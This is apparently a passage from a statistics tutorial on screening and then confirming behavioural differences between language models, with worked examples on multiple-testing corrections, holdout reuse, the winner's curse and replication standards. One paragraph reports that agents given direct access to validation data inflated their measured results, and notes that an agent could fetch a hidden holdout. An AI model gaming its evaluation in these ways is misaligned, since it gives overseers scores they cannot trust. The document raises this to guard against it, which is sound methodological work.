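The researcher has to correct for only 80 hypotheses, even though the search covered 1,000. The fresh answers had no influence on which cues survived, so the 80 cues can be treated as a list fixed in advance. *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) makes the same argument for the Bonferroni correction, which controls the family-wise error rate even when it counts only the hypotheses selected in the first part of the data. Confirmation also works when nobody recorded how many hypotheses the search covered, because the researcher only needs to know how many entered the retest.

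### Loose and strict screens compared

The table gives average results for the running example, with the same normal approximation as before.

| Design | Extra answers | Real differences kept | False differences kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen at 0.05, no retest | None | 32 | 48 |
| Screen at 0.05, retest at 0.05 | 8% | 28 | 2.4 |
| Screen at 0.05, retest with BH at 10% | 8% | 27 | 1.7 |
| Screen with BH at 10%, no retest | None | 14.5 | 1.5 |
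| Screen with BH at 10%, retest at 0.05 | 1.6% | 13 | 0.1 |
| One larger screen with BH at 10% | 8% | 17 | 1.8 |
| One screen of double size with BH at 10% | 100% | 34 | 3.6 |

With the same number of answers, a loose screen followed by a retest finds about 27 real differences, while a single BH screen finds about 17. The retest gives 82 more prompts to each of the 80 cues that passed the loose screen. The single screen spreads those extra answers over all 1,000 cues, so each gets only 6 or 7 more prompts. A real difference passes both cutoffs in the two-stage design, 0.05 and then about 0.036, 67% of the time. It passes the single screen's stricter cutoff of about 0.0018 42% of the time.

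A strict screen followed by a retest gives the list with the fewest false positives, but it can't recover the 25 or so real differences that the BH correction removed in the first stage. It suits a researcher who can follow up only a dozen findings. For most other purposes, the correction is more useful in the second stage than in the first.

Loosening the screen further doesn't help much. At a cutoff of 0.2, the screen would pass about 37 real differences and 192 false ones. The retest would require 23% extra testing, and BH would correct for 229 hypotheses, so the final list would again contain about 27 real differences. Using that extra testing to run more prompts for the original 80 cues would confirm nearly all of the 32 real differences among them.

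### When a single stage does better

A retest saves money only if the researcher can avoid collecting answers for cues that fail the screen. Suppose they have just 82 prompts per cue and have already collected every answer. If they screen at 0.05 on half the prompts and run BH at 10% on the other half, they find about 8 real differences, compared with 14 or 15 if they run BH once on all the data.

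*Planning for gold* (2024) finds that splitting the sample can still help in some observational studies that test many outcomes. In one set of simulations, a split that used 20% of the sample for planning had a power of about 0.24, compared with 0.16 for a Bonferroni correction on the full sample. But the same simple split often did worse than full-sample methods when there were fewer outcomes.

The advantage also disappears when real differences are common. If the models differed on 500 of the 1,000 cues, the screen would pass about 425 cues, and retesting them would require 42% more answers. The retest, with BH at 10%, would leave about 370 real differences and 2 false ones. A single larger BH screen using the same total number of answers would find about 457 real differences and 24 false ones.

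The case for a confirmation run is also weaker when each prompt contains several cues. The 8% figure for the retest assumes that every cue has its own prompts. If each prompt contained ten cues, the screen would need only 16,400 answers, and a retest with separate prompts for each surviving cue would add 80% to that number. A single BH screen with 80% more answers would find about 32 real differences, more than the two-stage design does. The researcher could narrow this gap by choosing holdout prompts that contain several surviving cues.

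### Analysing both stages together

The retest ignores how strong each difference was in the screen, so it treats a cue that barely passed the same as one with an enormous gap. This wastes information, a problem geneticists recognised in genome-wide association studies, which test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants in thousands of people to find those linked to a disease. To save money, geneticists often test every variant in some of the people and only the promising variants in the rest. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) argues for combining the data from both stages in the final test, instead of treating the second stage as a separate replication. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that the combined test is more powerful because it uses the strength of the first result, not only the fact that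 it passed a threshold.

The joint test has to correct for all the original hypotheses because it includes the screening data. If the researcher pooled both stages and tested the 80 surviving cues one-sided at 0.05, about 24 of the 48 false differences would pass, since the screening data already show a large gap for each. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* carries forward only the genes that pass its first stage but applies a Bonferroni correction for all 3,205.

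In the running example, joint analysis with BH at 10% over 1,000 hypotheses keeps about 30 real differences and 2 false ones, while a separate retest keeps 27 real differences and fewer than 2 false ones. The gain is larger under stricter error control. If the researcher used Bonferroni at 5%, joint analysis would keep about 18 real differences and a separate retest about 11. Genetics is a field with this kind of strict control, and its usual cutoff is 5 × 10⁻⁸.

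In exchange, the researcher gives up an independent check. Suppose B's refusal rate on deadline prompts is 32 points higher than A's in the screen but 1 point higher in the retest. The average gap of 16.5 points passes the joint test, although the new data show almost no difference. A gap of 15 points in the screen and 14 in the retest fails the joint test but passes a separate retest. A joint result isn't a confirmed difference in the sense used here, because some of its evidence comes from the data that suggested it.

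Joint analysis also requires the number of hypotheses the search covered, and any mistake in the screen affects the final result. If a faulty judge had wrongly labelled B's screening answers as refusals, replacing the judge for the retest would fix the retest's labels, but half of the pooled data would still have the faulty judge's labels. *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs* distinguishes joint analyses that assume the same effect in both stages from those that let the effect differ. The effect could well differ in a model comparison, for example if the holdout prompts came from a different source than the screening prompts.

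*Inferactive data analysis* (2017) describes tests that use both the screening data and the fresh data. They correct for the selection by measuring how unusual the result is among data sets in which the hypothesis would have passed the screen. These tests can have considerably more power than a test on the fresh data alone. But they need a precise selection rule, such as a cutoff of 0.05, so they can't be used when a language model picks the hypotheses it finds interesting.

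For a screen of two language models, a separate retest is usually the better choice. Model answers cost far less than patients' DNA samples did in 2006, so the researcher can make up for the lost statistical power with a larger retest. They can also report a joint estimate, as the body fat study did.

### How a holdout wears out

A confirmation run often leads to new hypotheses. For example, the deadline hypothesis fails, but the holdout answers suggest that B refuses more when the deadline is today. The same holdout can't test this new hypothesis fairly, because the hypothesis came from those answers.

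Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no rule could predict the label more than half the time. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. Its measured accuracy on the holdout was over 63%. The holdout had helped to choose the attributes, so it could no longer give an unbiased estimate of the classifier's accuracy. Combining all the confirmed cues into a score for how much stricter B is, and then measuring that score on the same holdout, would be the same mistake.

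Thresholdout is an algorithm that answers an analyst's questions about the holdout while revealing as little about it as possible. Suppose B refuses 38% of deadline prompts in the screening part. The researcher submits this figure, and the algorithm compares it with the holdout figure. If the two are close, for instance within 4 points, it returns 38%. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that its answers reveal almost nothing about any single prompt. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

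The number of questions you can answer with this method grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of the submitted figures are wrong. But the formal guarantee requires a holdout of about 1.4 million prompts to answer 100 questions about refusal rates, each to within 10 points, with 95% confidence overall, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than the proof requires, and say that the proof's values aren't meant for direct use.

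*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes a method that releases even less information. The researcher learns only whether a hypothesis passed, with no p-value or effect size. Until one passes, the next hypothesis can depend only on how many have failed, not on any other details of the holdout, so the sequence is in effect a list fixed in advance. A cutoff of 0.05/100 is therefore enough to test up to 100 hypotheses and stop at the first success. With a small holdout, this cutoff still greatly reduces power. In the running example, with 82 prompts, power would fall from 88% to about 31%.

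The correction becomes much stricter if the search continues after a success, because the next hypothesis may then depend on which earlier ones passed. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count these possibilities for agents that repeatedly modify an AI system and keep the changes that pass a fixed benchmark. If two of the first nine changes passed, they could have done so in 36 ways, and the tenth test has to allow for all of them. With one candidate per round and an overall error rate of 5%, their method allows the tenth test an error probability of about one in 5,000 if nothing has passed, and about one in a million if two changes have. In their experiments on a classification task, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements. Their own method accepted no false improvements, and its final performance was within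 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. However, their evaluation sets had thousands of examples, and a retest on 82 prompts would have almost no power at a cutoff of one in a million.

In practice, reuse often does less damage than these worst cases suggest. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents search for good machine-learning models by repeatedly checking a validation set. A second agent, which never saw that set, received only the training data and a short description of the best recipe. For one language model, a 16-token description was enough to reproduce the result, and a description that short can hold little information about accidental features of the validation set. The search also worked about equally well when the agents learned only whether each attempt had improved on the best so far.

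A small holdout allows much less reuse. With 5,000 validation examples and 50 attempts, Bertran and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. With 82 examples, the same formula gives about 19 and 37 points. When suitable new prompts are easy to obtain, the simplest solution is to use each holdout once and then move its prompts to the screening part. The reusable methods are more useful for prompts that are hard to replace, such as real users' requests.

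### What preregistration adds

To preregister a study, researchers put their hypotheses and analysis plan in a dated public record before they collect the data. Nakkiran and Błasiok object that this stops researchers from exploring data to find hypotheses. A two-stage design largely avoids the problem, because researchers can explore the screening part freely and register only the frozen list. Readers can then check that the direction, judge and cutoff stayed the same, and that the report covers all 80 hypotheses, including the 50 or so that failed.

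A registration doesn't prove that nobody looked at the holdout first. Running 13,120 prompts takes little time, so a researcher could do it privately, register only the hypotheses that passed, and publish the same answers as a confirmation. They could also register several versions of a plan and mention only one. And if the registered hypothesis is only that B is "harsher", they can make almost any result fit.

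Someone other than the researchers can keep the holdout. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals keep it hidden from researchers and tell them only whether each hypothesis passed. For a model comparison, a colleague could write the holdout prompts after the registration date.

Instructions alone are a weak safeguard when an agent carries out the search. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace and let the agents query them only through a program that returned a score or a yes/no answer. In a separate test, they gave agents direct access to the data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) points out that an agent with internet access could also download or reconstruct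 the holdout. It recommends cutting off that access or restricting which files the agent can open. For the paper's own study of economic forecasts, the researchers assembled the holdout data only after the agent had finished.

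## How much more does a confirmed difference tell than a discovered one?

A difference that passes a test on new data is much more likely to be real than one that has only passed the screen. The new data also give a better estimate of its size. The size of both gains depends on how common real differences are and how much power the tests have.

### From 4% to 40% to 92%

In the running example, the models truly differ on 40 of the 1,000 cues. Before any test, the odds that a given cue is one of them are 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. A test result multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the models differ on the cue divided by its probability if they don't.

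A real difference passes the uncorrected screen 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.05 = 16. The odds become

1/24 × 16 = 2/3,

which is a probability of 40%. In the retest on 82 new prompts, a real difference passes 87.6% of the time and a false one 5%, so the ratio is about 17.5. The odds become

2/3 × 17.5 ≈ 11.7,

which is a probability of about 92%.

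The retest provides only slightly stronger evidence than the screen. The final probability is high because the retest starts from odds of 2/3 instead of 1/24. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only because chance variation in the new data is independent of chance variation in the screening data. A second test on the screening answers would add very little evidence.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, made the same calculation for medical research, where several teams may test one hypothesis. Their formula also shows why failures to find a difference matter. If ten teams each test a cue with 80% power and at least one finds a difference, the difference has only about a 9% probability of being real in the running example, because any of the ten tests could produce a false positive. If at least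 three of the ten find it, the probability is about 78%.

The next table shows how the probability changes when real differences are rarer or when each model gives only 20 answers per cue in both the screen and the retest.

| Real differences among 1,000 cues | After the screen, 82 answers | After the retest, 82 answers | After the screen, 20 answers | After the retest, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
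| 200 | 80% | 99% | 58% | 92% |
| 40 | 40% | 92% | 19% | 65% |
| 10 | 14% | 74% | 5% | 31% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 22% | 0.6% | 4% |

When real differences are very rare, a single retest at 0.05 isn't enough. False differences pass it 5% of the time, so even with perfect power, a pass multiplies the odds that a difference is real by at most 20. A larger retest with a stricter cutoff, using 328 prompts per cue and a cutoff of 0.001, has a likelihood ratio of about 990, which would raise the 1.6% in the last row to about 94%.

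These figures are averages over all the cues that pass, and a narrow pass is much weaker evidence. In the running example, a cue whose retest p-value is exactly 0.05 has about a 57% chance of being real, compared with about 97% for a cue whose p-value is 0.0026.

Researchers can use the retest to estimate roughly how many of the differences are real. Suppose 30 of 80 cues pass, or about 38%. If real differences pass 88% of the time and false ones 5%, the share of real differences among the 80 is about (0.38 − 0.05)/(0.88 − 0.05), or 40%. The 88% is a guess about power, and the estimate would be too low if many of the real differences were smaller than assumed.

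### Why the screen exaggerates

The observed gap is the true gap plus chance error. With 82 answers per model, the standard error is about 7.2 points, and BH at 10% keeps only cues with an observed gap of at least 22.6 points. A cue with a true gap of 20 points can pass only if chance enlarges its observed gap, so the list overestimates the gap for every such cue it includes, an effect called the winner's curse.

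van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, give an exact formula for the exaggeration. If the true gap is θ standard errors and the cutoff is *c* standard errors, the average observed gap among the cues that pass is very nearly

θ + φ(*c* − θ) / (1 − Φ(*c* − θ)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. The exact version adds small terms for gaps that pass in the wrong direction. The BH cutoff of 0.0016 corresponds to *c* = 3.16. For θ = 2.8, the second term is 0.374/0.361, or 1.04, so the average observed gap is 3.84 standard errors, which overstates the true gap by 37%. For θ = 1, the second term is 2.51, and the observed gap is about 3.5 times the true one.

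Stricter cutoffs make this worse because a gap needs more luck to pass them. The table shows the average observed gap among cues that pass, with the same standard error throughout.

| True gap | Passed at 0.05 | Passed BH at 10% | Passed Bonferroni at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points (2.8 standard errors) | 22.5 | 27.5 | 32 |
| 7 points (1 standard error) | 18 | 25 | 31 |

A strict screen gives better evidence that a difference exists but a worse estimate of its size. Among differences that pass a Bonferroni-corrected test, a true gap of 7 points looks almost the same as one of 20. The smaller gap rarely passes, but a prompt bank may contain hundreds of small differences, so a few will pass.

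van Zwet and Cator prove that the exaggeration always grows with a stricter cutoff and shrinks with higher power. Low power can have a large effect. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts median power at 13%, and at that level a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average. More data help considerably. If the researcher doubled the screen to 164 prompts per cue, BH at 10% would overstate the 20-point gaps by only about 7%.

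### Why fresh data fix the estimate

Errors in the screening answers influenced which cues the researcher chose to retest. Errors in the new answers did not affect that choice, so they are as likely to shrink a gap as to enlarge it. Across retested cues with a true gap of 20 points, the retest gap averages 20 points.

However, if the researcher reports only the cues that pass the retest, the winner's curse returns. The average reported gap for these cues would be 21.7 points. If the true gap were one standard error, the average reported gap would be more than twice as large. The researcher can avoid this by publishing the retest results for all 80 cues.

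The exaggerated gap can also lead the researcher to make the retest too small. If the researcher takes the 27.5 points from the screen at face value, they will calculate that about 43 prompts give 88% power. But if the true gap is 20 points, 43 prompts give only about 65% power. *Genome-Wide Association Studies*, a textbook chapter, recommends that replication samples be larger than the original ones for this reason.

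### Intervals after selection

A 95% confidence interval for one cue extends about 14 points on either side of the observed gap. Over all 1,000 cues, 95% of these intervals contain the true gap, but among the 80 cues flagged by the uncorrected screen, only about 31 (39%) do. The screen flags a cue exactly when its interval excludes zero, so the intervals for all 48 false differences miss the true gap, which is zero.

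In 2005, Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a correction that gives each selected cue an interval with confidence 1 − Rq/*m*, where R is the number of cues that BH at level q keeps out of *m*. If the estimates are independent, the false coverage rate is then at most q. This rate is the expected share of selected intervals that don't contain the true gap. In the running example, BH at 10% keeps about 16 cues, so each gets a 99.84% interval, which extends 23 points either side of the observed gap. A cue with an observed gap of 27.5 points gets an interval from 5 to 50 points.

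These intervals are wide and still centred on the exaggerated gaps. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, correct the estimate itself by finding the true effect that best explains the observed one, given that only effects beyond the cutoff get reported. In the running example, this would reduce an observed gap of 32 points to about 30, one of 27.5 to 20 and one of 24 to about 4. Close to the cutoff, a difference of 3.5 points in the screen therefore changes the corrected gap by about 16 points.

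Another approach, which van Zwet and Cator favour, uses information about how large true effects usually are. If true gaps follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and the standard error is *s*, the researcher multiplies the observed gap by

τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

This removes the bias from selection if the assumption about true gaps is right. The assumption is wrong in the running example, where 960 gaps are zero and 40 are 20 points. Their standard deviation is 4 points, so the formula would shrink 27.5 points to about 6.5, far below the true 20. Van Zwet and Cator acknowledge that the method depends on assuming the right distribution. A retest doesn't require such an assumption and is usually practical for language models.

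### When only the winner is reported

The largest observed gap also tends to overstate the true gap, even without a cutoff. The 40 real cues in the running example all have true gaps of 20 points, but the largest observed gap among them would average about 35. Reporting the top cue as the one where the models differ most would overstate the difference, and another screen would probably rank a different cue first.

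AI leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score, have the same problem. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) used data calibrated to a public leaderboard and resampled the prompts to see how often the reported winner was truly the best model. This happened 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The paper proposes reporting a set of plausible winners that contains the best model with 95% confidence, and these sets held 8 to 35 models. Choosing the wrong winner may not matter much to a user if the top models are almost equally good, but the claim that one of them is best has little support.

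Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of the exaggeration in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly draw a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale this excess to the full number of tasks and subtract it from the reported score. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, the correction lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the correction.

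Xu and colleagues checked their method by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the held-out half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

Companies can enlarge the effect by testing privately. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one provider tested 27 private variants before making one model public. If all 27 were equally good, the best score would exceed their true score by about 2 standard errors on average.

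### What replications in other sciences found

Psychology provides a well-known example of how much effects can shrink. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 published studies, using the original materials where available and registering its analysis plans in advance. Ninety-seven of the original results were significant. If those effects had all been real and accurately estimated, about 89 should have been significant again, but only 35 were. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

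The other 62 findings were not necessarily false. The figure of 89 was calculated from the original effect sizes, which selection had probably inflated, so the real power of the replications was lower. But low power can't explain all the failures. The p-values of the failed replications were spread almost evenly between 0.05 and 1, as they would be if most of those effects were absent or very small.

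Original results with smaller p-values were more likely to replicate. Of those with p-values below 0.001, 63% were significant again, compared with 18% of those above 0.04. But *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compared first reports in biomedical research with later meta-analyses, which pool many studies, and found that first reports with p-values below 0.005 held up no better than other significant ones. One possible reason is that bias can produce small p-values as easily as real effects do.

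Genetics had a similar crisis earlier. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only 6 replicated consistently. Geneticists then adopted much stricter cutoffs and began to expect replication before publication.

Palmer and Pe'er collected 100 papers that had tried to replicate 1,652 genetic associations. Based on the original effect sizes, about 91% should have replicated at the 0.05 level, but only 48% did. The winner's curse explained most of the shortfall. In the 39 papers that used people of similar ancestry in both stages and reported sample sizes accurately, effect sizes corrected for the winner's curse predicted that 458 of 707 associations would replicate, and 457 did. So a third of the findings on a list can fail a retest even if most are real, because the effects are smaller than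 they first seemed.

Individual cases show the same shrinkage. *The projack* describes ten genetic variants linked to the skin disease psoriasis, among the strongest of 480,000 tested. All ten had weaker effects in a larger second sample. The variant with the largest original effect shrank comparatively little, as expected if it was far beyond the cutoff.

### What geneticists count as replication

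Geneticists argued for years about what counts as a successful replication. *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association*, a working group report, attributes the disputes partly to follow-up studies that tested different variants in the same gene. In a model comparison, this would be like finding a difference on prompts that mention a deadline and claiming to confirm it on prompts that mention being late.

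*Reporting and evaluating genetic association studies* requires the same variant to have an effect in the same direction in at least two populations. Studies also add a statistical cutoff. For example, *Genetic variation in TERT modifies the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* carried nine tests forward and required both a consistent direction and a p-value below 0.05/9, or about 0.0056.

Heller, Bogomolov and Benjamini (2013), in *Deciding whether follow-up studies have replicated findings*, proposed a stricter standard, under which a finding is replicated only if the effect is real in both studies. A small p-value in the second study alone isn't enough, because the effect might exist only there. The r-value of a finding is the lowest false discovery rate at which it can count as replicated.

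To call *r* findings replicated at level q, the researcher needs each of them to satisfy

first p-value ≤ *r*c₁q/*m* and second p-value ≤ *r*c₂q/R₁,

where *m* is the number of hypotheses in the first study and R₁ is the number carried forward. The weight c₂ is usually 0.5. The weight c₁ depends on a cautious guess at the share of hypotheses that are null in both studies, and a higher guess makes the first condition easier to meet. The p-values are one-sided, in the direction that the first study suggested. Heller, Bogomolov and colleagues (2015), in *Testing for replicability in a follow-up study*, proved that choosing the direction this way needs no further correction.

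Geneticists studying a kidney disease screened 444,882 variants and followed up 61. Heller and colleagues found that 7 of these had r-values of at most 0.05 and the other 54 had r-values of 1. In the running example, with 1,000 cues and 80 carried forward, a guess of 80% would leave about 13 real differences at a level of 10%, and a guess of 95% would leave about 19. A retest with BH at 10% leaves about 27, because it doesn't also require strong evidence from the screen.

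If both stages use the same two models and draw prompts from the same bank, a difference is real in both stages or in neither, so the ordinary retest is enough. The r-value is useful when the settings differ, such as when one team finds a difference through the API and another looks for it on the public website.

### What each kind of confirmation rules out

Some ways of repeating a test rule out more alternative explanations than others. Each method in the table also rules out the explanations in the rows above it.

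| Confirmation | Explanation it rules out | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers to the same prompts | Luck in the sampled answers | Peculiarities of those prompts |
| New prompts with the same cue | Luck in the choice of prompts | Mistakes the judge makes repeatedly |
| New prompts and a different judge | Habits of the first judge | Errors in the team's code, or choices it didn't report |
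| An independent team with its own prompts, judge and code | Mistakes particular to the first team | Mistakes both teams share, or another property that accompanies the cue |

The order assumes that each step includes the earlier ones. Having a new judge label the old answers may expose labelling mistakes, but it can't show whether the difference arose by chance from the particular answers or prompts. A new judge also helps only if it makes different mistakes, and two language models may make some of the same ones.

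Repeating the same kind of confirmation soon stops helping. Suppose 5 of the 48 false differences in the uncorrected screen came from the judge misclassifying B's polite phrasing as refusal. These would pass the retest as often as real differences do, so the probability that a confirmed difference is real would be 81% instead of 92%. Further retests with the same judge would eliminate the chance findings but not these five, so the probability could never rise above about 86%. A single retest with a better judge could remove them.

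Heller and colleagues similarly note that splitting one data set in half can't reveal problems that affect both halves. They describe laboratories that compared the same two strains of mice and reached opposite conclusions, each statistically significant, perhaps because of differences in staff or equipment. They also describe what may be the first recorded replication in another laboratory. In the 17th century, Christiaan Huygens travelled from Amsterdam to Robert Boyle's laboratory in London to show that an effect he had found in a vacuum didn't depend on his own apparatus.

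When replicating a difference, it is usually better to change one thing at a time. If an independent team uses new prompts, a new judge and different decoding settings and finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the original difference was false or depended on one of those details. *Genome-Wide Association Studies* recommends replicating first in the same population and only then in others. *Diverse convergent evidence in the genetic analysis of complex disease* uses "replication" for a test in a new sample from the original population and "validation" for a test in a different population.

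Even an independent confirmation doesn't show what causes a difference. The Open Science Collaboration notes that any alternative explanation for an original result may also explain its replication. If model B is reacting to the essay requests that often accompany deadlines, rather than to the deadlines themselves, every team that samples real deadline prompts may find the same gap.

### Why a failed retest doesn't prove there is no difference

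In the running example, about 50 cues fail the retest, and about 4 of them (8%) are real. A cue that passed the screen but failed the retest is therefore about twice as likely to be real as an untested cue, which has a 4% chance. This is because passing the screen multiplies the odds that a cue is real by 16, while failing the retest divides them by only about 7.7.

Small true differences fail a retest even more often. With 82 prompts, a true gap of 7 points fails about 74% of the time. Liu, Papasian and colleagues (2008), in *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?*, warn researchers not to expect that true genetic effects will always replicate.

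A confidence interval shows which differences a failed retest rules out. Suppose B refuses 10 percentage points more often than A in the retest. The one-sided p-value is 0.08, so the cue fails, but the 95% interval runs from −4 to 24 points, which doesn't rule out the 20-point gap the researcher was looking for. Such inconclusive results are common. In *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, only 5 of 304 first reports without a significant effect could rule out even a small one.

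To claim that the models behave alike on a cue, the researcher has to choose in advance a gap too small to matter, such as 5 points, and show that the whole interval lies within it. A 90% interval is usual because it corresponds to a one-sided test at 0.05 against each limit. With 82 prompts, this interval extends at least 10 points either way, so the researcher couldn't make the claim even if the observed gap were zero. If both models truly refuse 20% of the time, the researcher needs about 1,100 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that they behave alike.

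### Wording for reports

A report should state which tests a difference has passed. Some geneticists use a formal grading system for this, described by Ioannidis, Boffetta and colleagues in *Assessment of cumulative evidence on genetic associations*. It grades the amount of evidence, the extent of replication and the protection from bias on three levels each, then combines the grades into an overall rating of strong, moderate or weak. For model comparisons, plain labels with the numbers beside them would probably be more useful, because a single rating hides whether the weakness is a small sample or an unreliable judge.

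| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered | The difference passed the screen only | "B refused more deadline prompts than A in a screen of 1,000 cues. We have not retested this." |
| Confirmed on new prompts | It passed a test fixed in advance on new prompts | "On 82 new prompts, B refused 18 points more often than A (95% interval 4 to 32)." |
| Independently confirmed | Another team found it with its own prompts, judge and code | "A second team found a gap of 15 points on its own prompts." |
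| Not confirmed | It failed the retest, but the interval includes gaps that matter | "The gap on 82 new prompts was 3 points (95% interval −11 to 17), so a substantial difference remains possible." |
| No difference above 5 points | The whole interval lies within limits fixed in advance | "The gap on 1,100 new prompts was 1 point (90% interval −2 to 4)." |

Researchers should estimate the size of a confirmed difference from the retest alone. If they also report the difference measured in the initial screen, they should warn that selection has probably exaggerated it. They should also state how many prompts they screened, how many they retested, how many failed the retest, and which multiple-testing correction and judge they used.

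The 92% from the running example doesn't belong in such a report because it depends on how many cues truly matter and how large their effects are, which researchers can only estimate in a real study. To state a probability, they can give a range, such as 74% if 10 of the 1,000 cues matter and 92% if 40 do.

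## What have studies that screen and then confirm found?

Since 2023, researchers have built several systems in which a language model proposes differences between two sets of texts and a later step tests the proposals on other texts. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, D5, and applies it to 675 pairs of collections, such as reviews by first-class and economy passengers, or texts from two language models. The researchers split each collection in half. GPT-3 read samples from one half and proposed 60 descriptions, for example "mentions feelings of paranoia". A smaller model judged how often each description fitted the texts in that half, and D5 kept descriptions with a p-value below 0.001. For a subset of the results, crowd workers then rated random samples from the other half. Because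 people did the second rating, a mistake that the smaller model made repeatedly was less likely to pass both stages.

VibeCheck, which Dunlap and colleagues released in 2024, looks for differences in manner between language models and checks whether they predict which model wrote an answer. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Quintin Pope and colleagues present a method that validates its findings with rigorous statistics and makes sure that both models answer comparable prompts, which they say tools like VibeCheck don't do.

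### Side effects of changing a model

Pope and colleagues compare a model with a modified version of itself. They use three prompt banks: 135 groups of statements about personality and values, 50 groups of sentence openings from Wikipedia, and 15 groups of questions that invite common misconceptions. For each group, GPT-5 reads a sample of answers and writes one description of how the two versions differ.

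A second model, Qwen3-Next, then acts as judge. It reads the description and one held-out prompt and answer, without being told which version wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the original model. A one-sided Mann–Whitney test checks whether the original model's answers get higher ratings, and BH at 5% corrects for all the descriptions from one prompt bank. Every group gets exactly one description, so the number of hypotheses is fixed in advance and BH works even though a language model writes them.

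The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality and values (of 135) | Wikipedia sentences (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Reasoning distillation trained a Llama model on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing changed ten facts in another Llama model by altering its weights directly. Unlearning retrained a third model to forget Harry Potter. The counts for unlearning were low even though it had the largest sample, with 400 answers rated by the judge per description, compared with 200 for knowledge editing and 120 for distillation.

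Pope and colleagues measure the strength of a description by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the modified one, with ties counting as half. A useless description scores 0.5. If A refuses 20% of deadline prompts and B refuses 40%, and the judge gives all refusals one rating and all other answers another, the AUC is 0.60. The distillation descriptions that passed averaged between 0.70 and 0.74. The unlearning descriptions for Wikipedia sentences averaged 0.59, which makes them about as easy to see as the gap in refusals.

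Knowledge editing had the strangest effects. One of the ten edits taught the model that Abel Seyler had died in Tirana, the capital of Albania. Given some Wikipedia sentences about entertainers, the edited model described the entertainers as political figures, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The description of this change had an AUC of 0.88 on the prompts where GPT-5 had found it, but only 0.56 on other groups of prompts. The edits changed scores by an average of only 1.5 percentage points on a standard benchmark, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer.

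After unlearning, the model left more of the Wikipedia sentences blank or completed them vaguely. None of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter.

The results for the misconception questions are probably less reliable than the counts suggest. Each of the 15 groups contains about 54 questions, and GPT-5 had already used some of them to write the group's description. To get 120 to 400 rated answers per description, the researchers had to use several answers to the same question, which the Mann–Whitney test treats as independent.

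The counts also depend on the judge. Pope and colleagues repeated the tests with two other models as judges, and the next table gives the totals over all three prompt banks.

| Judge | Distillation (of 200) | Knowledge editing (of 200) | Unlearning (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 158 | 88 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 160 | 42 | 1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 134 | 50 | 2 |

All three judges put the changes in the same order, but a reader who saw only the Gemini results would conclude that unlearning had almost no side effects. Gemini's lower counts don't show that the other judges' findings were false, because a judge that is worse at telling the versions apart has less statistical power.

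### Rare differences and common ones

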